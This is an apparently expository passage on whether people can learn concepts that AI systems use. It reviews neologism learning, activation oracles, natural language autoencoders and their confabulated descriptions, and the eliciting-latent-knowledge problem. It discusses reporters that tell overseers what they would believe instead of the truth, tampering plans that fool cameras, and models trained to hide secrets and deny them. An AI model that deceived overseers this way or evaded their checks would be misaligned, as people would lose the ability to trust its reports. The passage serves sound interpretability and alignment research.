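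The engineer does need to know what depends on the pattern. Even if she could sort all 60 disputed alloys from their partners without an error, her answer to "Do you want it?" would still be a guess if she had no idea what the pattern does. The retinal case is easier because the ophthalmologists were learning to see a difference between men and women, which they already understood, and they knew why it can matter to a diagnosis. The pattern in the alloys has no meaning for the engineer yet.

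None of the studies measured all three abilities in the same people. The Game of Hidden Rules would be a good way to do this, because its players sort coloured shapes into buckets by a rule that the experimenters know exactly. So far, Mathew, Wang and colleagues have mainly used it to study how machines transfer what they learn from one rule to another (*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, 2026). Their work with people compares the play of those who had a bot's help with the play of those who did not.

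Sorting can, however, lead the engineer to the knowledge she lacks. Once she can recognise the pattern, she can check photographs of old cables to see whether the ones that cracked had it. She doesn't need to be very good at recognising it. Suppose she spots the pattern only as well as the ophthalmologists spotted a man's eye, and looks at 60 pairs, each with one cable that cracked and one that held. If the pattern made the difference in every pair, she will pick the cable that held as the one with the pattern in about 40 pairs. If the pattern has nothing to do with cracking, she will do so in about 30. If she treats 35 or more as a sign that the pattern matters, she will be right about 90% of the time, as long as both possibilities are equally likely beforehand and her mistakes are independent.

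A single judgment at that level of accuracy provides less than a tenth of a bit of information, but asking again helps here. It didn't help in the original example because she saw no difference between the alloys. The system could make the same comparison faster and with fewer mistakes if it had the photographs, but she would then have to rely on its account of what the pattern does. With 15 minutes of training, she might be able to check that herself.

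## Giving the distinction a name

The retina lesson relied partly on descriptions in ordinary words. The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that nobody can write such a description for some distinctions that machines draw. If developers could describe the crystal pattern in terms the engineer already understands, she might not need to learn it from photographs. If no existing words fit, developers could try making up a new word.

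### The case for new words

A *neologism* is a new word, here one for a concept that existing words don't capture. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need neologisms to understand each other, since their concepts differ. Part of their argument is that words are convenient. Chess players could say "one piece attacking two others at once", but "fork" is quicker. Words can also be combined. Anyone who knows what a house is can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be harder if we had to describe a house in a paragraph instead of naming it.

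New words may also stop researchers from fooling themselves. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a unit its own label, as a reminder not to assume it matches the human concept.

A good neologism has to be at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around a table would be too specific to use twice, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues give a similar example from chess. Knowing that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is too vague to help anyone control or trust the program, while a full record of the network's calculations is too specific. The crystal pattern could well meet their standard, because the system uses it to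 sort alloys that are new to it.

A name alone does not explain a distinction. If the system uses "skelled" for alloys that have the pattern and asks the engineer whether her cables should be skelled, she is no better off than before. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they add that a new word should name something the learner could grasp with help. For the engineer, "skelled" would be a placeholder, like "density" for Carey's schoolchildren.

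Chess players learned what a fork is by seeing forks on the board and talking about them, not from the word "fork". If the engineer had learned to spot the pattern from photographs, "skelled" would be useful, because she could ask for alloys that are "skelled but cheaper". Until then, she needs a description, and it wouldn't matter much if it were long. Hewitt and colleagues want short words because people use them again and again, but an engineer with one question about a bridge can read a page of clumsy prose.

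### Teaching a model a word

One way to get a description is to teach a language model the new word and ask what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, do this in five steps:

1. They add one new word to the model's vocabulary. The model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The new word gets its own embedding, and everything else in the model stays frozen.
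2. They collect ordinary questions and add "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the blank. They pair each question with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. They adjust the new word's embedding until the model favours the answers that show the concept.
4. They ask the model what the word means. They call its reply a *self-verbalization*.
5. They replace the new word in the request with the model's description and measure whether the answers still show the concept. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

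The model was Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The training used 700 questions with three sets of answers each. Gemma was never given a definition of the new word, so it could describe the word correctly only from what it had learned by producing the answers. For the longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma 12 questions about the word and used a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to condense the replies into a single instruction.

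They scored each word or description by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers:

share of the gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. When Gemma was asked for "a statement answer", using one of its own synonyms, the average fell to 7.0. "Statement" therefore closed (42.9 − 7.0) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 86% of the gap. A score above 100% means the answers showed the concept more strongly than the training answers did.

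| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
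| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The new words worked well and behaved to some extent like ordinary words. Users could ask for an answer that was *not* flattering, or combine two new words in one request. Combinations closed only 52% of the gap when Gemma was trained on a single phrasing for each word, but 76% when it was trained on a variety of phrasings.

The synonyms did much worse, and some of them may not describe the concept at all. The researchers started each new word from the embedding of either "accurate" or "single". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Plugging in "accurate" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, not much less than the 36% for "exact".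 Researchers could check whether synonyms merely reflect the starting point by training the same word from several unrelated starting points and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

The long descriptions are also not purely Gemma's own account. For the "like" concept, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected the frequent use of "like" in Gemma's replies and added it to the description. This matters if the aim is to find out what a model can report about itself, but the engineer wouldn't care whether the description of her alloys came from the system or from something observing it.

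### Asking for a "lack" answer

In an early, informal version of the experiment, the researchers trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence" and "lack". According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers had hoped for words like "short" or "concise" and at first took the result for a failure.

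Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". Its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and finished with "Repeat." The same request also shortened responses from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never seen the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

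Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that people see as unrelated to the concept but that affects machines similarly. According to the blog post, asking Gemma for a "single-sentence" answer does not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" describes the new word better than the researchers' own label. This looks like a small case of inductive ambiguity. The training answers were single sentences and also terse. The researchers had the first feature in mind, but Gemma also learned the second.

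It is less clear that "lack" is machine-only. Nobody tested it on people, and someone asked for "a lack answer" might guess they should leave something out. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so similar training might explain why the word worked on both. In the later systematic experiment, "lack" was not among the synonyms Gemma gave for the single-sentence word.

Even so, the case shows why plug-in evaluation is the wrong test for the engineer. It measures what a description does to a machine, so a description can do well even if a person would learn nothing from it. A clear description can also fail. In the position paper, the researchers told an ordinary Gemma model to keep its answers within a certain length range, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Its answers never fell within the range on the questions they tried, though any person would have understood the instruction.

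The highest-scoring description in the table would mislead a reader. To create the training answers for the "wrong answers" concept, the researchers asked a strong model for replies that were factually wrong or fatally flawed. The questionnaire produced a description that calls for random words, strings of characters, cut-off sentences and misspellings. It closed 127% of the gap because gibberish is certainly wrong, but someone who relied on it would think gibberish was a typical wrong answer and might overlook a fluent, plausible falsehood.

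### Words for concepts people lack

Most of the concepts in these experiments already have ordinary names. Besides the seven in the table, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for five more specific concepts, including references to islands and to payments. These are useful for testing the method, because the researchers can tell whether a description is right, but they show little about concepts that people lack.

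Two experiments come closer. In the position paper, the researchers had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a new word on the ones it rated highest. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. The researchers learned something about how Gemma rates answers, but they did so by observing how the word changed its answers.

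In the later paper, they trained a word for answers that Gemini would find more probable than a reference answer. The definition fits in one sentence, but people would find it hard to sort answers this way by eye. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when Gemma was given five examples instead. So researchers can give a model a word for a distinction that people can't easily draw. The engineer would also need a description of the word, but the researchers did not test any.

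According to the blog post, nobody knows when self-verbalization works, or whether it is less likely to work for concepts less closely tied to particular words. The crystal pattern would be an extreme case of such a concept. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) found that a model asked about a neologism will occasionally make up new words to explain it. In that case, the engineer wouldn't understand those words either.

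### Turning activations into text

Other methods describe a model's activations directly. The simplest is to label individual features, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders, and test whether each label predicts when its feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this test can't distinguish a label for what the feature represents from a label for something that accompanies it. If thick oxide always accompanied the crystal pattern, "thick oxide" would pass the test as a label for the pattern's feature.

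An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on a wide range of questions in the hope that they could also answer questions unlike those in training. If this worked, the engineer could ask an oracle, "What do these alloys have in common?" But oracles are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

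A question can also lead an oracle to make up an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by ten points in either direction. One oracle, applied to a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an explanation about memorable brand names.

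Their own method does without questions. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the two together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor does worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The descriptions for three Claude models captured between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

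That formula doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalise it for drifting from that style. This probably favours concepts that already have names. Even at 80%, the descriptions miss a fifth of the variation, which could easily include a distinction as small as the crystal pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't put it into words at all.

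Researchers have nevertheless learned new things from the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Descriptions can evidently reveal information that a model has registered but doesn't report, though in these tests people already had words for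 all of it.

### How much is invented

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four publicly released autoencoders. A separate language model was given only the autoencoders' descriptions and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. It was right 79–86% of the time, and it picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

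Some unsupported claims are true, because a description may correctly report something about the model that isn't in the text, such as a plan for the next line of a poem. But many are plainly invented. A description might get the right Korean dynasty but name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest trusting broad themes over details, and trusting claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

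Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding the verbalizer for true ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Their method also needs a judge to compare each claim with the text, and a judge couldn't do that for claims about a crystal pattern nobody had noticed before.

The engineer also needs a particular detail rather than a theme. Her two readings agree about 940 of the 1,000 alloys, so a description could be right about nearly everything and still miss the difference between them. Denamganaï (2026) tested something close to this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. He took descriptions of a model's activations and made alternative versions with one claim changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law. He used the autoencoder's reconstructor as a stand-in for a human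 reader and counted how often the original description led to a better reconstruction than the alternative. The original led to a better reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but did better than versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

That figure comes from 35 conversations and a single autoencoder, and its 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than chance. Denamganaï also assumed that the original descriptions were true, which the high rate of invention makes doubtful. But the poor result has a plausible explanation. Two descriptions that differ in one claim are worded almost identically, so the reconstructor turns them into almost the same activation, and training never requires the verbalizer to rule out a description that is only slightly wrong.

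Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does, just as a passport number identifies a person without revealing anything about them. However, there is evidence that some of what is in a description affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a model planning a rhyme, and used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme accordingly. This doesn't show that every claim in the description affects behaviour.

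*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help to predict behaviour. A predictor reads a conversation and estimates whether changing the prompt would change the model's response. It can also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and labelled features. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several of these tools, including the autoencoders, did not improve on predictions made from the conversation alone. The engineer asks the same kind of question when she asks whether the system would still approve an alloy that lacked the pattern.

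### Trying a description on the engineer

In nearly all of these tests, a machine reads the description. None of them measures whether a person who has only the description can sort new cases as the system does. The engineer needs to know this, and testing it would take little effort.

The developers could use the 20 spare pairs of alloys, where only one alloy in each pair has the pattern. They could give the engineer a description of the pattern, the data sheets and the microscope photographs, but no labelled examples, and ask her which alloy in each pair fits the description. If she guessed, she would get about 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about one time in 50.

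Other metallurgists could take the same test with different help. One group would get only the word "skelled". A second would get a description of an unrelated pattern, to check whether any description makes people look more carefully. A third would study labelled photographs with no accompanying words, to show how much the description adds to examples, a question the retina lesson left unanswered.

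A language model should also take the test, using the same description and data. If the model succeeds and the engineer fails, the description may be another "lack", or it may refer to something she can't see in the photographs. The developers could find out which by giving her measurements of the features the description mentions. If both fail, the description is probably bad. If the engineer succeeds, the model's failure doesn't matter.

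The test should include near misses, since descriptions seem to be weakest there. The description "thick oxide" would get a perfect score if every alloy with the pattern also had thick oxide. The developers could polish the oxide off some samples that have the pattern and pair them with oxidised samples that don't. An engineer who had learned only to look for oxide would then choose the wrong sample from each pair.

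Getting a description to test is harder. Natural language autoencoders are built from copies of the model they describe, but a network trained on measurements of metal can't write English, so developers would have to connect it to a language model and start the training with descriptions of alloys in existing metallurgical terms. They could then ask for the difference between the two alloys in each pair, rather than a description of each. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has begun to test whether autoencoders can do this for language models, partly with word analogies.

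This might work if the pattern is an unusual combination of things metallurgists already know, such as small crystals that all lean the same way near the surface. If it isn't, the description will probably just list familiar features that often accompany the pattern, and the engineer will do badly on the near misses. She might still learn the pattern from photographs. In that case, the third premise would be true of her alloys but the second would be false, and the word "skelled" would be useful.

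## Reporting the difference in facts the operator understands

The engineer would not need a description of the pattern if the system reported its consequences, for example that cables made from the 60 disputed alloys would probably crack within forty years. The third premise of the pessimistic argument would then be false in her case.

She would have to trust the answer, though, since she can't wait forty years to check it. A system that has learned to give answers engineers accept might tell her the cables will hold, simply because an engineer who read the data sheets would think so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the general problem of how to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world, including things the people asking can't see for themselves.

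### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve.

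Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One sequence might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect in both cases, but to predict it correctly, the predictor's calculations would somehow have to account for the swap or the picture. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled those too.

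Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI could run the vault during training, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough for people to spot. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer these questions correctly will still do so when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

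To show how this can fail, they imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with networks of linked variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". A *direct translator* is a reporter that works out the person's variable from the predictor's, in this case by checking which point contains the diamond. A *human simulator* is a reporter that uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

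| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy robber takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, where both reporters are right, so the data don't favour the direct translator. Mistakes in the data favour the human simulator. If people get 100 of 10,000 training answers wrong in a predictable way, a perfect human simulator will match all 10,000, while a perfect direct translator will match only 9,900.

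This is another inductive ambiguity, since the training answers fit both "say what is true" and "say what a person would believe". The two readings differ on the perfect fake, which people would label wrongly, whereas the user in the tank story could correctly label the American tank in the sun.

### Which facts anyone can check

Christiano had earlier called a fact *inaccessible* if nobody can check it and a model trained on checkable facts would not produce it as a by-product. Alice's next words are accessible, because one can wait and listen, but her thoughts may not be, even if a model has to keep track of them to predict her words well. Similarly, an engineer can more easily check whether a machine breaks tomorrow than whether one of its parts has hidden damage.

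It is unclear which kind of fact a crack forty years from now is. The engineer can't check it before she builds the bridge. But if the system predicts next year's wear by simulating how the metal ages, the same simulation might also work when extended to forty years. Christiano was unsure whether predictions carry over to longer periods like this. Ignoring every inaccessible fact would do harm. Similarly, a company that made every decision by quick experiments on things it could easily measure would end up with code it couldn't maintain and customers who had lost patience, because neither problem would show up in the measurements until it was too late.

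The engineer has an advantage over the owner of the vault because cracks eventually show. Suppose she finds records of 40 old cables that looked equally good on their data sheets, and 20 of them later cracked. A reporter that simulated an engineer reading the data sheets would call all 40 sound. A direct translator with information about cracking should pick out many of the 20 that cracked. The test is only partial, because a reporter could also pass it by simulating a better-informed engineer who had read the inspection reports too. That reporter might still fail on a new alloy that cracks for a reason no engineer knows.

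### What feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. They begin by separating truth from honesty. An answer *y* to a question about some fact *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *y*′,

P(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | what the system observes),

where P is the system's own estimate of the probability. If the alloy system puts the chance of a crack at 70%, "it will crack" is the honest answer, even if the cable turns out to hold. Under suitable conditions, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to get honest ones.

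But people can reward only what they believe to be true. Friedl and colleagues consider systems that earn the highest possible reward however their surroundings change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every such system will give the answers the evaluator would accept rather than honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, the system may still learn to do this, because honesty and agreement with the evaluator lead to the same best behaviour in training. A method that judges only behaviour can't show which the system has learned. Someone might train a program on correct labels for buggy and sound code and find that it later approves subtle bugs a human engineer would miss.

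The title is stronger than the result. The second theorem shows that training of this kind may produce a dishonest system, but not how often it does. It also doesn't cover methods that favour some systems over others because of how they work inside. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes their result more worrying because the difficulty arises even without a concept gap. In one of their examples, a drone sends its laser-scanner readings to both an AI and a person. The person receives all the data but can't interpret them, much like the engineer with her microscope photographs.

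### Teaching people what the predictor has learned

Christiano and colleagues propose a training method, look for any plausible case in which it would fail, and then try to repair it. Their first repair is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while the people watching check three others and find nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the people watching will get this case wrong. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred. It would then fail only when a plan depends on something no human understands, such as an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

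At that point people lack the concepts to understand what is happening in the vault, and the next proposal is to have AI helpers do research and teach people what they find, so that people can label cases they could not have understood before. Christiano and colleagues grant that the helpers might be honest and extremely good at this, but object that explaining a discovery may take far more computation than making it. The predictor learned by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors, and nothing requires the results to make sense to anybody. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

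They want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without it, because otherwise developers who skip it will have an advantage. They consider their argument about the resources required only plausible, and accept that somebody might show that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can. The retina studies support their argument somewhat, since people who had learned the differences that researchers could describe still did much worse than the best network. Few people have tried to explain the remaining differences, so we don't know whether that would take a lot of effort.

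For a single bridge, the engineer's employer might gladly pay for an explanation that took ten times as much computation as finding the pattern. The extra computation matters more for a system that makes thousands of such decisions a day, where a slow explanation for each would cancel the benefit of having the system.

### A model with no diamond in it

If the predictor's model of the world is so good, people could try to adopt it. In a proposed method called *imitative generalization*, a computer searches possible changes to people's model of the world and picks the one that would let them predict the footage best. People then use the improved model to operate the vault and answer questions about it. Ideally, this would teach them about transistors without changing their ideas of diamonds and robbers.

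But the model that predicts best might not contain those ideas. An *ontology* is the set of basic things and properties used to model the world, and an *ontology mismatch* occurs when no parts of the system's ontology correspond simply to the person's concepts. People who adopted such a model would predict the footage very well, but they might not know how to use it to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

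A mismatch could take several forms. A person might think about solid objects where the predictor thinks about atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example helpful but doubt it will come up much in practice. A predictor might also work at a higher level than people do, for instance by forecasting social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, where the predictor relies on a tangle of regularities that nobody would recognise as concepts. In 2021, they could recognise only some of what happened inside large language models. Cammarata's recent estimates suggest that single neurons are more recognisable than that, though combinations of neurons may not be.

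The alloy system might represent a crack as a surface along which atoms have separated. That definition would be long but clear enough for a reporter to use. If the system instead forecast failure rates for whole families of alloys, the reporter would have to work out what those rates implied for one cable. In a messier case, the system might predict failure from a thousand small correlations combined, with no part of the network representing a crack.

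A simpler possibility is that the system has no information about cracks. It may have detected that all 20 approved alloys share the pattern without representing anything about what the pattern does. In that case, no method of eliciting knowledge could help the engineer. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something that corresponds to nothing in the system's model. "I can't tell" seems the best reply, but a human simulator would answer "no crack" if an engineer would confidently say so.

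### Recognising the right translation

Christiano and colleagues do not think ontology mismatch makes the problem hopeless. They ask readers to imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program, a computer to run it and a way to watch the results. Working out the program's rules from scratch might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. But we could watch ourselves walking around in the simulation and compare what we saw with what the program was doing at each step. Once somebody found how the program represents people and tables, our understanding might "click into place", perhaps within a few years.

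The hope is plausible because checking a translation can be easier than finding one. A proposed translation of "crack" should pick out the cables that visibly cracked, and it should imply that cracks spread under heavier loads and never close up by themselves. A translation that passed dozens of unrelated tests would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence. But a human simulator would also pass most of them, because it contains everything people believe about cracks. Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognise the right translation for any predictor, but did not have one. Their hope also assumes that only one translation fits, and whether that is true depends on when one agent's concepts can be matched to another's at all.

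### Choosing a reporter by how it works

Since the two reporters behave alike in training, developers could look for a difference in how they work. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. A penalty for complexity should therefore favour the translator when the predictor is small. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose the simulator always takes 10 million parameters, and the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor but 100 million for a very large one. The penalty then favours the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one, where honesty probably matters more.

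A penalty for computing time has a similar weakness, though the translator can save time by reusing the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever set of training questions might make this saving enough to favor the translator. They also considered rewarding reporters that answer early in the predictor's calculation, since the predictor computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera will show. As a counterexample, they describe a robber who first sabotages the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. A human simulator can then answer before the translator, because what people will believe is settled once the camera shows a false picture, while the robber has yet to decide whether to take the diamond.

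Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two nights differ only in whether people could see the tampering, and the reporter reports it only on the night when they could, it is probably simulating people. However, a more sophisticated simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent.

None of these methods works in every case that Christiano and colleagues could think of. This standard is demanding, and a method that fails in a contrived case might work well on a real alloy system. In practice, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter detected tampering, because a reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably not simulating a person. The engineer could likewise send an alloy for further tests whenever one reporter predicts a crack. This would stop working if developers rewarded the reporters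 for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

### Why they stop at familiar questions

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call *narrow* elicitation. They want correct answers to questions people already understand, in cases where anyone who knew what was happening would agree on the answer. They explicitly leave out borderline cases and the explanation of new concepts. They also accept that people may have no way to ask about some important events.

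Existing methods already fail on plain questions about diamonds, so there is little point in arguing about harder ones yet. Narrow elicitation may also be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to learn, people can leave the hard questions to their wiser future selves. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so nobody needs a precise ruling on borderline cases.

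Their examples show how much this leaves out. Imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, and an AI with a model of viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like the answer to be yes, because something real causes such clusters of illness and "miasma" is the only word these people have for it. If someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. But Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer here as a failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague, and they do not require the AI to explain viruses.

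They treat a strawberry the same way. If an AI assembles a strawberry atom by atom, they want to know whether it came from a strawberry plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant. They don't need to settle whether it is really a strawberry. If it didn't come from such a plant, the AI may say that something beyond human understanding happened, or even that the atoms came together by chance.

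Such an answer would be enough for the engineer if the pattern matters only because it prevents cracks. If she is told "These 60 will crack, for reasons you have no concept for," she knows what to do. That answer may even be more useful to her than learning to see the pattern.

Narrow elicitation is limited when the operator doesn't know what to ask. For example, cables without the pattern might never crack but hum loudly in the wind. She would understand that at once, but might not think to ask about it. The system could compare the two readings on thousands of familiar facts and report the largest differences, but it would have to decide which differences count as large and which to put first. Being able to report safely on the questions she asks doesn't settle how to choose among facts she never asked about. If the two readings agree on every fact she understands, narrow elicitation has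 nothing to report, and it is doubtful that she has a preference between them.

### Extending a word to new cases

A reporter that went beyond familiar cases might also have to know what people value. Suppose a training method always produces a reporter that never wrongly says "yes" and correctly answers at least one case that people can't. People could add that case to the training data and train again. If they can keep doing this without getting stuck, the reporters together will eventually answer every case, including some where it isn't clear what the question means.

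If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. It seems wrong to call that dog healthy, whereas a mirror-image diamond is still as good a diamond as before. People treat the two cases differently because they want different things from dogs and diamonds. To apply "healthy" and "diamond" correctly in such cases, a reporter would need information about those wants, but its training data contained only plain factual questions. Either it got this information elsewhere, or no training method can do what the argument supposes.

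A comment in the LessWrong discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* replaces the argument from repeated training with a simpler one. It describes two situations that look identical to the reporter, including the answers to all the easy questions, but the right answer to one hard question is yes in one and no in the other. A reporter that must never say "yes" wrongly can't say "yes" to that question in either situation, even where "yes" is correct. So no such reporter can answer every question correctly from limited data.

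Both arguments apply to reporters that must answer every question. A reporter that is allowed to say "unclear" can avoid them, and a planning system can stick to plans for which the answer is clear. How often the answer is clear depends partly on how the engineer words her question. "Will this cable crack?" stays clear for nearly any alloy, but "Is this alloy suitable?" becomes unclear for a new kind of metal, because the answer depends on what she wants from it, and 20 approved alloys are only partial evidence of that.

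### Finding what a model leaves unsaid

Experiments have tested an easier version of the problem, in which a model represents one thing and outputs another. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. These answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and made a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". When the name was "Bob", for example, models trained on addition accepted totals whose first digit was one too high, and models trained on the locations of cities answered that a city was in the northern hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich.

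The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on Alice's questions. A probe could have learned to detect either the right answer or the answer the model was about to give, since these were the same for Alice. On Bob's questions, the best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between his answers and hers. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind scored an area under the curve of 0.79. A probe that followed Bob scored 0.53, and one with full access to Alice's answers scored 0.87, so the best kind closed about 75% of the gap.

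These results are encouraging because the probes mostly behaved like direct translators when they could have copied Bob's answers. But while probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was going to output. The researchers could choose a good layer because they had both sets of answers to compare.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information and deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best techniques let it guess correctly more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the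 user's gender, but they were largely ineffective for the secret word. Techniques that read the model's activations helped less than ones that changed how the auditor prompted the model.

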